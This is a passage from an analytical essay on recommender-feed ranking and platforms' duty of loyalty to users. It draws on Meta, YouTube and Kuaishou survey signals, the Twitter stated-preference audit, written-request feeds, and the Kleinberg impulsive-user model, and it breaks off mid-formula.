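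The proxy model learns from these labels. Meta's is a logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability. The inputs include the platform's existing predictions of likes and other actions, the user's past behaviour, facts about the video and signs of displeasure. Bakhshi and colleagues value the survey partly because the answers overlap so little with engagement signals. But the less they overlap, the harder it is for the model, which relies mostly on behaviour, to predict the answers of people who were never asked.

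Finally, the prediction changes the ranking score. In Meta's formula, p is the predicted probability of a yes:

final score = base score + boost − demotion

boost = α if p > 0.76, otherwise 0

demotion = β × (0.38 − p) if p < 0.38, otherwise 0

Engineers tune α, which is positive, and β, which lies between 0 and 1. They set the upper threshold so that about 80% of boosted videos would get a yes, and the lower one so that about 60% of demoted videos would get a no. Videos between the thresholds keep their original score. By the survey's standard, about 40% of demotions are mistakes.

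If we apply these thresholds to our three clips, with the "worth the time" probabilities as p, the cooking lesson (0.80) gets the boost, the friend's news (0.60) is unaffected, and the outrage clip (0.30) loses at most 0.08. With α at 0.5, the cooking lesson rises from 0.58 to 1.08 and ranks first. But no choice of α or β would rank the friend's news above the outrage clip, because the demotion is too small to close the 0.36 gap between them.

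### The weight and the quality of the prediction

TikTok's formula is simpler. It multiplies each predicted survey answer by a weight and adds the result to the other scores, with no neutral zone. If our platform does the same with p(worth the time), the order depends on the weight:

| Weight | A, outrage clip | B, cooking lesson | C, friend's news | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.64 | A, C, B |
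| 1 | 1.30 | 1.38 | 1.24 | B, A, C |
| 2 | 1.60 | 2.18 | 1.84 | B, C, A |

The cooking lesson overtakes the outrage clip once the weight passes 0.84, and the friend's news overtakes it at 1.2. A weight of 2 reproduces the user's own order. The survey gives no reason to choose 2 over 1, because the user answered questions about the clips, not about how much those answers should count against watching and commenting. A company could add a survey term, announce it and still keep the outrage clip on top by setting the weight at 0.5.

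The table also assumes that the platform knows the true probabilities. One platform at the 2024 workshop told Cunningham and colleagues that its models' predictions typically correlated at about 0.2 with users' actual answers (0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect prediction), though some did better. That is weak, but the realistic maximum is well below 1. Even a model that knew the exact probabilities for our three clips would reach only about 0.41, because a user with a 0.80 chance of saying yes still says no one time in five.

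A model with little information keeps its predictions close to the average. Suppose it predicts 0.50 for the outrage clip, 0.62 for the cooking lesson and 0.57 for the friend's news. At weight 1, the outrage clip still ranks first, followed by the friend's news and the cooking lesson, the same order as without the survey. The cooking lesson reaches first place only when the weight passes 3.5. All three predictions also fall between Meta's thresholds, so Meta's formula would change nothing. A platform can therefore give the survey a substantial weight and still serve much the same feed. Several platforms also found that the same model performed differently across subjects, such as cats and politics, so a good average may hide poor predictions on subjects where errors matter more.

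In January 2026 Meta described its User True Interest Survey model, which ranks videos on Facebook Reels. Meta asks randomly chosen users to rate how well a video matches their interests, on a scale from 1 to 5, and collects thousands of answers a day. It converts the answers to yes/no labels and uses them to train a small layer that takes the main ranking model's predictions as inputs.

Meta had previously guessed at people's interests with rules of thumb, and users agreed with 48.3% of the video matches those rules identified. The new model raised this share, called precision, to 63.2%, and it found 66.1% of the videos that users considered a match, up from 45.4%. In a randomized A/B test on more than 10 million people, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84%, total engagement rose by 5.2%, and violations of Meta's content rules fell by 0.34%. Meta also reports better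 retention but gives no figure.

This is good evidence that a survey can change what people see and that they notice the difference. It is weaker evidence about their best interests, because Meta used the same question to train the model and to evaluate it. Our user might agree that the outrage clip matches his interests very well. Meta also uses the model to choose candidates, so the survey can bring in a cooking lesson that the older system would never have scored.

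Kuaishou has gone further and trained the answers into the ranking model itself. Li and colleagues first build a small side network that learns to place videos users called satisfying above those they called unsatisfying. They keep it separate because the far more plentiful clicks and viewing times would otherwise drown out the survey. A second step then pulls the main model towards the survey preferences, using an adapted form of direct preference optimization, a method for training language models on people's choices between two answers. Training minimizes a combined error:

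total error = behaviour error + λ₁ × survey error + λ₂ × alignment error

Over a seven-day test in two parts of the app, satisfied answers rose by 0.9% and 0.5%, and dissatisfied answers fell by 0.7% and 1.1%. Watch time rose by about half a percent in both.

This design is awkward for a regulator. The app ranks videos using only the main model's output, so the ranking formula contains no survey term. The survey's weight is instead set by λ₁ and λ₂, which apply during training. An engineer could set both to zero before the next training run without changing the published formula.

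### "Will you come back?"

Bakhshi and colleagues measured what they call Retentive Relevance by asking users how likely they were to return to the platform to see more posts like the one they had just watched. They compared this question with two more familiar ones, using answers collected in 18 countries between December 2024 and January 2025. They then tested how much each answer helped predict whether the user would return the next day. The baseline model already included the user's activity on the day of the survey and over the previous 28 days, along with details of the user and the video.

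| Survey answer added to the model | Answers collected | Correct predictions | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 78.0% | 0.830 |
| Likely to return for more posts like this | 63,708 | 83.0% | 0.860 |
| Worth your time | 76,263 | 78.0% | 0.828 |
| Matches your interests | 58,872 | 78.2% | 0.838 |

Only the question about returning made a statistically significant difference. It also raised correct predictions from 73% to 76% for users with little history on the platform. Bakhshi and colleagues cite this as the reason to rank by Retentive Relevance rather than the alternatives.

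Unsurprisingly, asking people whether they will come back predicts well whether they do. It is less clear whether a signal selected for that purpose belongs in a feed that owes its users loyalty. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025), a paper on Pinterest's recommender, explains that retention matters to companies because it typically brings more growth and revenue than short-term interactions do. Meta had one question about whether the video was worth the user's time and another about whether the user would return. The first is about as close to the user's interests as one question can get, but Meta preferred the second because it predicted the outcome the company wants.

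A user can answer the two questions differently for the same clip. Our user may know that he will be back tomorrow for more outrage and still think that today's clip wasted his evening. Bakhshi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.63 between people's average answers to the two questions within a type of content, which is substantial but low enough to allow many such cases. Returning to a service also doesn't prove that it is good for someone. Allcott (2019) found in a randomized experiment that four weeks off Facebook raised people's subjective well-being and reduced their use of it afterwards.

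Bakhshi and colleagues argue that asking users about their future intentions serves both users and the platform, because people come back for content they value. They add that it lets users say what they want instead of having it inferred from their clicks. They support this with a 14-day A/B test of the boost and demotion formula. Sessions per user rose by 0.03%, with a margin of error of 0.026, and the like rate rose by 0.17%. Signs of displeasure changed much more, with reported content falling by 1.36%, negative feedback by about 1.5% and "not interested" clicks by 2.6%.

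The drop in complaints is the strongest part of this case. If people kept coming back purely out of compulsion, there would be no particular reason for reports to fall. If the company gains slightly more use and users see less that they dislike, the feed satisfies the baseline rule, at least on these measures, and would be unlikely to fail the model statute's test.

But the published results don't show whether users in the test were more likely to say that videos had been worth their time, which is the most relevant comparison. Meta could have measured this with its survey. Bakhshi and colleagues also acknowledge that their evidence covers only next-day return and a two-week experiment, and does not establish longer-run value to users. Users rate one video at a time in the survey, so it misses the effect of a whole session. For example, a tenth clip might be as good as the first but cause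 the user to lose an hour's sleep.

Meta may also not have had to choose. "Matches your interests" did not significantly improve the prediction of who would return, yet Meta reports that ranking Reels by the same question improved retention. Both can be true because the prediction compares people, while the ranking result compares feeds. People who see well-matched videos today may be no more likely than others to open the app tomorrow, but a better-matched feed could still bring everyone back slightly more often. A survey question can therefore be useful for ranking even if it doesn't help predict who will return, so Meta's table is a poor reason to reject "worth your time".

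Selection of this kind may be common. Several platforms at the 2024 workshop said that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention but others did not, depending on the survey wording and how they defined retention. A company that tries a dozen questions and keeps the one that tracks retention ends up with something close to a retention measure, even though every answer came from a user. Lv, Hogg and colleagues, who built the interest survey model, are open about seeking retention. In their 2025 RecSys abstract, listed in the conference's *Wednesday Poster Session*, they write that they want users to feel "this app knows me!" and therefore stay for the long term.

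### Choosing the question

Small changes in wording produce different answers. Workshop participants had often found significant differences between asking whether a post makes you angry and whether it would make people angry, or between asking whether you like a post and whether it is good for the world. They also found it hard to get answers other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. "Worth your time" is a low bar, and in practice it hardly separates videos people found somewhat worthwhile from those they found very worthwhile.

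The cut-off between yes and no can matter as much as the question. Meta's "worth your time" survey offers five answers, from "completely" to "not at all", with "somewhat" in the middle. Suppose the probabilities in our example count only the top two answers as a yes, and that also counting "somewhat" raises the outrage clip from 0.30 to 0.55 and the cooking lesson from 0.80 to 0.90. At weight 1, the outrage clip now scores 1.55 and the cooking lesson 1.48, so the outrage clip returns to the top even though the user's opinions have not changed.

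YouTube responded by setting a higher standard. A 2018 version of its survey offered mostly superlatives, from "not good" through "extremely good" to "absolutely outstanding". Arab News reported that the company had begun promoting videos that its model predicted people would rank among the best they had watched recently, to prevent the bad feeling that follows hours of uninspired viewing.

In 2021 YouTube explained that adding watch time to its rankings had not been enough, because people could regret what they watched as well as what they clicked. So it began to measure "valued watchtime", which counts only time spent on videos that users rate four or five stars out of five. It also asks users who give a very high or very low rating why they chose it. A model trained on the survey answers predicts ratings for everyone else, and YouTube keeps some answers out of the training data to test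 the predictions. Its current *Recommendations* page still lists satisfaction surveys among the signals it uses.

Fortune (2019) pointed out a weakness of surveys when YouTube was considering measures of "responsible" viewing. Loyal fans tend to give glowing responses, especially to stars. Becca Lewis, a Stanford researcher, noted that a channel that critics accused of promoting white supremacy had more than 30 times as many likes as dislikes on its latest videos. People mostly watch what they already agree with, so a satisfaction survey partly measures how well the feed has matched them with views they already hold.

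YouTube accepts this up to a point. It says that a viewer may be very satisfied with a video claiming the Earth is flat, but that it still does not want to recommend such videos. It uses human evaluators to judge the quality of news and information, and lets their judgement override clicks, watch time and survey answers. In fiduciary terms, this is a best-interests model, since an obedient platform would recommend more such videos to the satisfied viewer. It may also be something other than loyalty, because YouTube justifies the policy by its responsibility to society as well as to its users.

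Surveys can give such decisions some legitimacy, since a platform that demotes clickbait can point out that its own users called it low quality. But Cunningham and colleagues observe that a company can also experiment with wording until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a more controversial intervention. They cite former Facebook employees who claimed the company asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. Demoting misinformation may well have been right, but if the company picked the question for the answers it would produce, those answers are poor evidence of what users independently wanted. The same technique would work just as well for demoting a competitor's links.

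Still, a harmless-sounding question can affect what users see. When Facebook added predicted "worth your time" answers to its ranking of political posts in a 15-day test in 2020, views of misinformation fell by 12%, even though the question didn't mention misinformation.

Facebook's use of the "world" question later that year shows that the company decides how much weight users' answers get. In a test called "P(Bad for the World)", Facebook reduced the reach of posts that its model predicted users would call bad for the world. According to Gizmodo, which drew on reporting by The New York Times, a strict version reduced sessions and time spent on the site, so Facebook released a milder version with a smaller effect on both. SFist's *Facebook Grapples With How Misinformation and Hate Speech Are Very Profitable* (2020) quotes the internal memo: "The results were good except that it led to a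 decrease in sessions."

The episode does not prove disloyalty to the individual user, because a post can be bad for the world and still be good for the person who enjoys it. The company could also argue that people's opening the app less often was evidence of what they thought of the stricter feed. But a "worth the time" term would face the same launch test, and the company could weaken it for the same reason.

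## Stated preferences, controls and written instructions

The platform decides how much weight to give a user's survey answers. An instruction should carry more weight, at least under the obedience model of loyalty. Users can already instruct a feed by pressing "not interested", picking topics in a settings menu or, on several large platforms since late 2025, typing a request in ordinary language. A platform can also move towards obedience without instructions by ranking posts according to what people say they value.

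All these approaches assume that what people say contains information their clicks lack. In *Behaviorism is Not Enough*, Ekstrand and Willemsen (2016) complained that designers mostly built and judged recommenders by watching what users do. They urged designers to also listen to what users say about the items, the recommendations and the control they want.

### The Twitter audit

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence from a real feed that what users say they want differs from what they click on. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 Americans who used Twitter at least a few times a week. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets from each person's engagement-ranked timeline, covering the page so that participants wouldn't see the tweets before rating them.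 At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then rated both sets, mixed together in random order.

For each tweet, participants reported the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also judged how partisan the tweet was and whether the author was hostile to a political out-group (the side the author opposes). The table shows how the engagement timeline differed from the chronological one in standard deviations (SD), which measure how much each rating normally varied. Milli and colleagues registered all these comparisons before collecting the data.

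| Outcome | Engagement timeline compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors | +0.47 SD |
| Anger expressed by authors, political tweets only | +0.75 SD |
| Anger felt by readers | +0.27 SD |
| Partisanship | +0.24 SD |
| Hostility to a political out-group | +0.24 SD |
| Readers' view of their own out-group | −0.17 SD |
| Readers' view of their own side | +0.08 SD |
| Readers want to see such tweets | +0.06 SD |
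| Readers want to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 SD |

Readers also felt slightly sadder, more anxious and happier. Milli and colleagues had expected the engagement timeline to leave people in a better mood, because platforms pick algorithms that bring users back. That expectation was the only one of their five hypotheses the data did not support.

The last two rows matter most for loyalty. Overall, people slightly preferred the tweets that the algorithm chose, but they liked its political tweets less than the ones they would have seen in chronological order. If a court used the chronological feed as the baseline and stated preferences as the measure of users' interests, Twitter's feed would pass as a whole but fail on political tweets. A platform could fix this by scoring political posts differently. Facebook did something similar in 2021, when it stopped using predicted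 comments or shares to promote political posts, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

Milli and colleagues then built a third timeline from stated preferences. They had not registered this exploratory part in advance, so it deserves less confidence. They scored each of a user's roughly twenty tweets 1 if the user wanted to see more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user did not want more like it. The ten highest-scoring tweets made up the new timeline, with ties broken at random.

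The timeline based on stated preferences was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the engagement timeline. But it was less partisan almost entirely because it showed fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents, and less hostile because it showed fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common in both timelines. A feed that gives people the politics they ask for may therefore reinforce views they already hold, although readers' feelings about either side afterwards did not differ significantly between the two timelines.

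This result may be partly due to the small pool of tweets. Users might welcome polite tweets from their opponents, but there may have been few among the twenty available, half of which were selected for engagement. Milli and colleagues also tried breaking ties in favour of the less hostile tweet instead of at random. This greatly reduced hostility to out-groups without increasing the share of tweets from the user's own side. That version should appeal to anyone designing a loyalty rule, because it only reorders tweets that the user said they valued equally.

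The audit has other limits. It captured a single moment for each user, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users generally. The chronological baseline also reflected the algorithm's past influence on whom people followed, as other chronological feeds do.

### Actual and ideal preferences

The question "Do you want to see this?" can still mean two things, because a user may want to watch an outrage clip and also wish that he didn't want to. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) built a recommender for each meaning. They first asked 898 people how much they would "ACTUALLY" want to read each of 52 news articles, and how much they would "IDEALLY" want to. They then used these answers to train models that predicted both ratings for ten of the articles from people's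 reactions to the other 42.

In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants reacted to the 42 articles and received one recommendation, which was the article they would actually want most, the one they would ideally want most, or a random one. The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the actual and ideal choices differed. All ratings below are on a seven-point scale.

| Outcome | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
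|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off after reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Felt the company had their best interest at heart | 3.43 | 4.00 |
| Likely to use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

People who were offered their ideal article were also willing to pay about a fifth more for the service. Khambatta and colleagues conclude that both users and companies could gain from recommenders that learn what each person is striving for.

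The experiment comes unusually close to measuring perceived loyalty, and it suggests that people can tell when a recommender caters to their aspirations. But 60% of those offered the article they would supposedly most like to read preferred a random one from a set of ten. They also enjoyed the recommended article less. The ideal recommender favoured articles such as personal finance tips over a paternity scandal, and participants may have called the tips time well spent because they felt they were supposed to. The effects also come from a single article that everyone was required to finish, so they are weak evidence about a feed that people can leave.

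A smaller study, *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026), looks at how people explain the gap. The researchers gave Americans aged 18 to 24 a minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight posts and react naturally. Participants then divided ten coins among eight similar posts according to what they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave more coins to high-quality sources but did not engage with them more. The researchers interviewed 20 of those who engaged with low-quality news but gave it one coin or none. They left out four people who showed no such gap, so the interviews cannot be used to estimate how common it is.

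In the interviews, participants built a news feed for one of three fictional users from a set of 15 posts. These feeds were less similar to an engagement-ranked feed than random feeds were, and they put more trustworthy sources near the top. They also mixed left- and right-leaning content about as much as the engagement-ranked feed did. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that following stated preferences need not create echo chambers.

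Participants had different tasks in the two studies, which may explain why this appears to contradict the Twitter audit. Milli's participants said what they wanted to see themselves, whereas Kim's chose for somebody else from a deliberately balanced set. People may choose a more varied feed for others than they would for themselves. If so, a platform could get a partisan feed or a balanced one depending on which question it asks, and could describe either as what its users want.

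### Why few people use controls

Platforms can include any user in a survey or experiment, but they learn from controls only when users choose to use them. Cunningham and colleagues report that on most platforms, at most a few percent of users adjust what their feeds show, not counting use of the follow button. On Twitter, between 1% and 10% of users had opted out of the ranked feed. Some platforms have tried introducing controls at sign-up, prompting users later or putting a control on every item, and one platform found that participation could rise as much as tenfold. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Bringing Better Feeds to Life* similarly attributes low use partly to the controls themselves, which are often limited and hard to find in settings. It recommends offering controls for whole topics as well as single posts.

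People who rarely use controls may still be unhappy with their feeds. According to internal Meta documents quoted in a Massachusetts lawsuit, young users rarely changed their settings and found it "overwhelming" to try to change their notifications. In figures from the same lawsuit, 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to turn the option on, while 35% left them hidden when Meta hid them by default.

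If the two groups were otherwise alike, about 65% of people cared enough to bring the counts back and 0.72% cared enough to hide them. The remaining third or so kept whatever Meta gave them. These people gave no instruction for an obedient company to follow, so the company's choice of default decides what they see. Meta therefore couldn't reasonably cite the 0.72% as proof that hardly anybody wanted the counts hidden, nor could a critic cite the 35% who left them hidden as proof that a third did.

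Even rarely used controls can improve everyone's feed. Facebook found in 2022 that people used negative reactions only about 0.5% as often as positive ones, but it still trained a model to predict dislikes, partly from clicks on the X in the corner of a post, and added the prediction to its ranking. "Worth your time" ratings rose by 3.3%, and the prevalence of "viral inflammatory content" fell by 8–10%. Used this way, a click on the X is both an instruction about one person's feed and evidence about what other people would dislike.

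Pooling these clicks gives people a reason to misuse them. Cunningham and colleagues describe users who report or block posts to push them down in other people's feeds, sometimes in coordinated groups. Platforms respond by capping the influence of such signals or scoring each user's trustworthiness. Promoters can exploit positive controls too. *Forget 'Subscribe'* (Houghton, 2026) advises musicians to extend their reach by mobilizing fans to steer their own feeds on Instagram, Threads and TikTok.

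Under the obedience model, a fan who asks to see more of a band is entitled to get it, even if the band suggested the request. The request becomes a problem when it changes what other people see. A platform could follow each instruction fully in that user's own feed and give it little or no weight in other people's feeds. This would remove most of the incentive to cheat, but it would also lose some of the benefit that Facebook found.

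### Feeds that take written requests

A fixed set of buttons cannot cover everything people might want from a feed. Some participants at the 2024 workshop thought a language model could help by accepting requests in ordinary words, but they doubted that people who rarely press a button would write whole sentences. Several platforms have since tried this approach.

Instagram launched "Your Algorithm" in December 2025. According to Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025), the tool uses AI to summarize the topics that shape a user's recommendations and lets the user type in topics to see more or less of. It first covered Reels, the short-video feed, and by June 2026 it also covered the main feed. A recommended post may now carry a label, such as "From Running", naming the interest that led to it. But users cannot ask for fewer ads, as Engadget's *Instagram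 wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026* points out.

Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026) describes a more public version. A Threads user writes a post beginning "Dear Algo", followed by a request, and the feed adjusts for three days. Anyone else can repost the request to apply it to their own feed. A public request is convenient during a basketball game, but a recovering alcoholic may not want to announce that he would like to see fewer posts about drinking. Threads added another tool, "Your Algo", in June 2026, according to Ammon News' *Social media's next evolution* (2026).

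YouTube's version creates a feed separate from the main one. It grew out of a 2025 test in which some users could tell a chatbot what they wanted to watch (Keverenge, 2026, *YouTube is finally giving you more control over what shows up*). Users can now describe a topic, type of video or mood, and save the result. *YouTube lifts custom feed limit to 3, or 8 for Premium members* (Rijo, 2026) reports that prompts expire after 30 days without use, that the feature works only in English for signed-in users in the United States, and that YouTube is still tracking its effect on creators' views and revenue. Users must also have their search history switched on, according to EconoTimes' *YouTube Adds Custom Feeds as It Updates Mobile Home Navigation* (2026), so they have to let YouTube keep more data before they can instruct it. Facebook introduced written prompts for its main feed and Reels in October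 2026, according to MediaPost's *Facebook Launches Prompt-Based Feed, Reels Customization* (2026).

Companies take some commercial risk with these tools. Social Media Today noted that letting people choose their own topics could reduce viewing of Meta's Reels, but added that most people who want more control won't use it.

### From a sentence to a ranking

*Social Media Feed Elicitation* (Popowski, Wu et al., 2026) shows how a feed can select and rank posts using only a written description of what the user wants. A language model reads thousands of posts from Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build feeds, and discards those irrelevant to the description. It then rates how well each remaining post matches the user's wishes, and the system orders the feed by these ratings alone, ignoring likes and other engagement.

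The hard part was getting people to describe the feed they wanted in enough detail. They wrote things like "unbiased news" without saying which countries they cared about or how much background they wanted. Popowski and colleagues call this the "articulation gap". They address it with an interview in which a language model asks about the feed's purpose, then which topics belong in it, then what makes a post good or bad. The model offers examples along the way and turns the answers into detailed instructions.

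They tested this on 400 people. Everyone first wrote a description unaided. Half then did the interview, while the other half wrote a second description after reading a list of things to consider. Each person compared the two resulting feeds without knowing which would come first.

Of those interviewed, 48% preferred the feed from the interview, 29% preferred the one from their first attempt and 23% were neutral. With the written list, preferences split almost evenly, so people seem to need questions and examples more than advice. However, an interviewer that offers examples can also influence what people say they want. A commercial platform could use the same technique to suggest whatever topics sell the most advertising.

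*PILOT* (2025) describes a design that gives the language model less power. Users can type what they want more or less of, and the model helps them express it, but it never scores or reorders posts. Fixed rules do that, so the same settings and pool of posts always produce the same order. Users can also inspect what the system recorded, see how it affected the feed, and pause or undo it. *Improving social media for democratic discourse* (Cheng, Farzmahdi and colleagues, 2026) likewise proposes pairing written instructions with a log that users can edit. Such a record would help a court as well as the user, because it would show what the user asked for and when.

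Commercial feeds are harder to check because they combine requests with engagement. Suppose our user asks for more cooking and less outrage, and the platform adjusts its score like this:

score = p(watch) + 4 × p(comment) + w × match

Here match is 1 for a clip the user asked to see more of, −1 for a clip they asked to see less of, and 0 for any other clip. The company chooses w.

| w | A, outrage clip | B, cooking lesson | C, friend's news | Order |
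|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.64 | A, C, B |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.64 | A, B, C |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.64 | B, A, C |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.08 | 0.64 | B, C, A |

With w at 0.1, the company can truthfully say it moved cooking up in response to the request, but the outrage clip still ranks first. Words like "more" and "less" don't specify how large w should be. If the platform can recognize the clips in question, "Never show me this" is easier to enforce, because a single violation proves disobedience.

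Meta's announcements for Threads and Instagram give no figures on how closely the feed follows a request. Popowski and colleagues measured whether people liked the results, but only on their own system. An outside auditor could set up pairs of accounts with the same history, make a request from one account in each pair, and count how many posts on the topic each account receives over the following weeks.

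Such a test should also cover what happens when people act against their own instructions. If our user asks for less outrage on Monday and watches an outrage clip on Tuesday, a system that keeps learning from behaviour may treat the lapse as a change of mind. Cheng and colleagues want written instructions so that feeds reflect people's conscious goals and not just their habits, and an instruction that the next click can override would do little to achieve that.

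### How much authority an instruction deserves

The main reason to follow instructions is that users endorse them. When our user asks for cooking, he is at least expressing a view about what his feed should do. He never decided that it should be full of outrage; the platform inferred that from the clips he watched. Following his request also avoids much of the paternalism of a best-interests duty.

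One objection is that people's answers are unstable. A participant in Kim's study remarked that people might feel liberal some days and "something else" on others. Popowski and colleagues point out that people often discover a preference only when they see a post that goes against it. Expiry dates are a crude remedy. On Threads, a request lapses after three days and the usual ranking resumes, whether or not the user has changed his mind, whereas a conscientious agent would ask him first.

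People may also describe who they would like to be. Someone who requests lectures on monetary policy and then skips them all may have misjudged his interest in the subject, and a feed that kept recommending them would follow his request without helping him. How a choice is framed also affects the result. In Khambatta's experiment, replacing "actually" with "ideally" changed which article people received, and Meta's choice of default changed what a third of users saw. A company could use either technique to manufacture the choices it wants, as Richards and Hartzog fear.

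These objections are sound, but most of them apply at least as strongly to clicks, which vary with mood and depend on the layout and on which items the platform put at the top. The objections are therefore a poor argument for going back to optimising for engagement. They do support treating an instruction as provisional and checking it with the user from time to time, much as a financial adviser reviews a client's objectives. Researchers have also tried to infer people's considered preferences from their behaviour. This would spare users the typing, but they would no longer explicitly endorse the preferences the system acts on.

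Instructions leave evidence, so it is easier for a court to establish that a user asked for less of something and kept getting it than to establish what would have been good for him. The outcome under some statutes already depends on whether a user expressly requested something. But a duty to follow instructions can apply only to the feeds of people who give them. If those people remain a few percent of users, that duty alone would leave almost every feed unchanged, and the company's default would need another standard, presumably the user's best interests.

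The two models can also conflict when a user does state a preference. Suppose a teenager with an eating disorder asks for more videos about extreme dieting. An obedient platform would supply them. A platform bound to serve her best interests could refuse, but it would need some evidence about her interests other than her request.

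## Inferring considered preferences from behaviour

Behaviour could supply some evidence of users' considered preferences if a platform interpreted it more sceptically than it does when ranking by engagement. Several methods still use clicks and viewing times, but treat them as clues to what the user would want on reflection. These methods assume that people often act on impulse against their own wishes, which the Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues supported for political tweets.

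### A user with two selves

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a feed to a bowl of potato chips at a party. A host who finds the bowl empty cannot tell from that alone whether the guest who emptied it loved the chips or was hoping the host would take the bowl away.

Their model splits the user into an impulsive self and a deliberate self, and describes a session with four quantities:

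- **v** is the average value of an item to the deliberate self.
- **W** is what the user could gain by spending the same time elsewhere.
- **q** is the probability, after each item, that the deliberate self still wants more.
- **p** is the "moreishness" of the content, meaning the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self, so that the user moves on to the next one without deciding to.

The deliberate self stays interested for 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. After that, the impulsive self may carry on for another p/(1 − p) items. These bring the user nothing and cost W each. This gives:

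session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

The deliberate self foresees all this, and does not open the app if the utility would be negative. Suppose v is 3, W is 1 and q is 0.5, and the platform makes its content steadily more moreish:

| p | Items per session | User's utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| Above 0.8 | 0 | 0 (the user quits) |

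A platform that tracks session length would see nothing but improvement until the user left.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging content is not the best content for the user, it must be more moreish than the best content, or hold the user's interest for longer while giving less value per item, or both. The second can happen without any impulse, as when someone watches a long series of instructional videos because nobody offered a short one. With p at 0, replacing content that has v = 3 and q = 0.5 with content that has v = 1.5 and q = 0.8 lengthens the session from 2 items to 5 and cuts utility from 4 to 2.5.

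Quality can also rise with moreishness. If v = 3 + 2p, utility climbs from 4 to 5 as p goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls. A rule against anything that appeals to impulse would leave this user worse off. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that maximizing engagement comes close to maximizing utility when no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value. A platform accused of disloyalty could argue that its content meets these conditions, but it should have to produce some evidence.

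The paper contains no user data, but it suggests tests that any platform could run. One is to insert a break into the feed. People who still want the content will carry on, so if many leave at the break, impulse was probably keeping them there. Another is to switch on autoplay and see which subjects gain the most viewing. If viewing of celebrity gossip rises far more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish. A regulator could ask for the results of both tests.

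The platform in this model wants to make users happy, so it has no conflict of interest. It mistakes long sessions for happiness, which is a failure of care. The mistake is harder to call a failure of care once the company has seen the results of a break test and carried on as before.

### Anchoring "value" to one trusted signal

Our platform's engineers had to pick a weight for comments and chose 4. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, propose learning from data how strongly each action indicates that the user values a recommendation. They treat value as a hidden yes-or-no fact about each recommendation and estimate its probability from everything the user did. This requires one action with a clear meaning, which they call the anchor. On Twitter they chose the "See less often" button and assumed that users never press it on a tweet they value.

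A simplified example shows how the anchor works. Suppose users press the button on 1% of posts, value half of all posts, and never press the button on a post they value. They must then press it on 2% of the posts they don't value. If they press it on 0.8% of the posts they comment on, then 40% of those posts had no value to them (0.8/2), and the probability that they value a post they comment on is 0.60. If they press it on only 0.2% of the videos they finish, the probability that they value a finished video is 0.90. Assuming that users value 80% of posts would raise these probabilities to 0.84 and 0.96 but would not change their order.

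The example works only if commenting has no other connection with pressing the button. Real actions depend on one another, so the full method uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of which actions make which others more likely. Milli, Belli and Hardt fitted it to three days of interactions with recommended push notifications on Twitter. Treating the actions as unconnected produced mostly negative probabilities, which are meaningless. A second version made most engagement look like evidence against value. The reason turned out to be that people usually open a notification before deciding that they dislike it. With that link added, the estimates became plausible:

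| What the user did | Estimated probability that the user valued the tweet |
|---|---|
| Opted out of notifications | 0 |
| Clicked the notification in the app | 0.65 |
| Watched the video | 0.77 |
| Followed a link | 0.84 |
| Replied | 0.93 |
| Lingered for more than 12 seconds | 0.95 |

This roughly agrees with industry experience. Platform representatives at the 2024 workshop told Cunningham and colleagues that longer and more effortful engagement is more valuable, although they were judging its value for retention.

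Milli, Belli and Hardt report no engagement figures, because a measure of value ought to differ from engagement. They checked only that the actions relate to one another as expected, and they list comparison with surveys as a further test. The study shows that a platform can compute such weights, but not that using them would make users better off.

The figure for replies gives reason to doubt this method. A user who enjoys arguing, or cannot stop, has little reason to press "See less often", so the method might well still rank the outrage clip first. "Value" here comes close to meaning that the user did not object. The fitting also required assuming that randomly chosen notifications had no value while half of those chosen by Twitter's algorithm did. This favours the existing algorithm, because any action it had learned to provoke will look like a sign of value. The paper acknowledges this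 risk for clicks.

### Watching when users come back

In *System-2 Recommenders*, Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024) infer users' tastes from when they start their next session, rather than from what they do during a session. They reason that a session which appealed to impulse may bring someone back within hours, while a useful one keeps bringing them back over a longer period.

They model visits as a Hawkes process, a statistical model first applied to events such as earthquakes, in which each event temporarily raises the chance of another. Every past session adds two terms to the rate at which the user returns:

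added return rate after time t = I × a × e^(−at) + U × b × e^(−bt)

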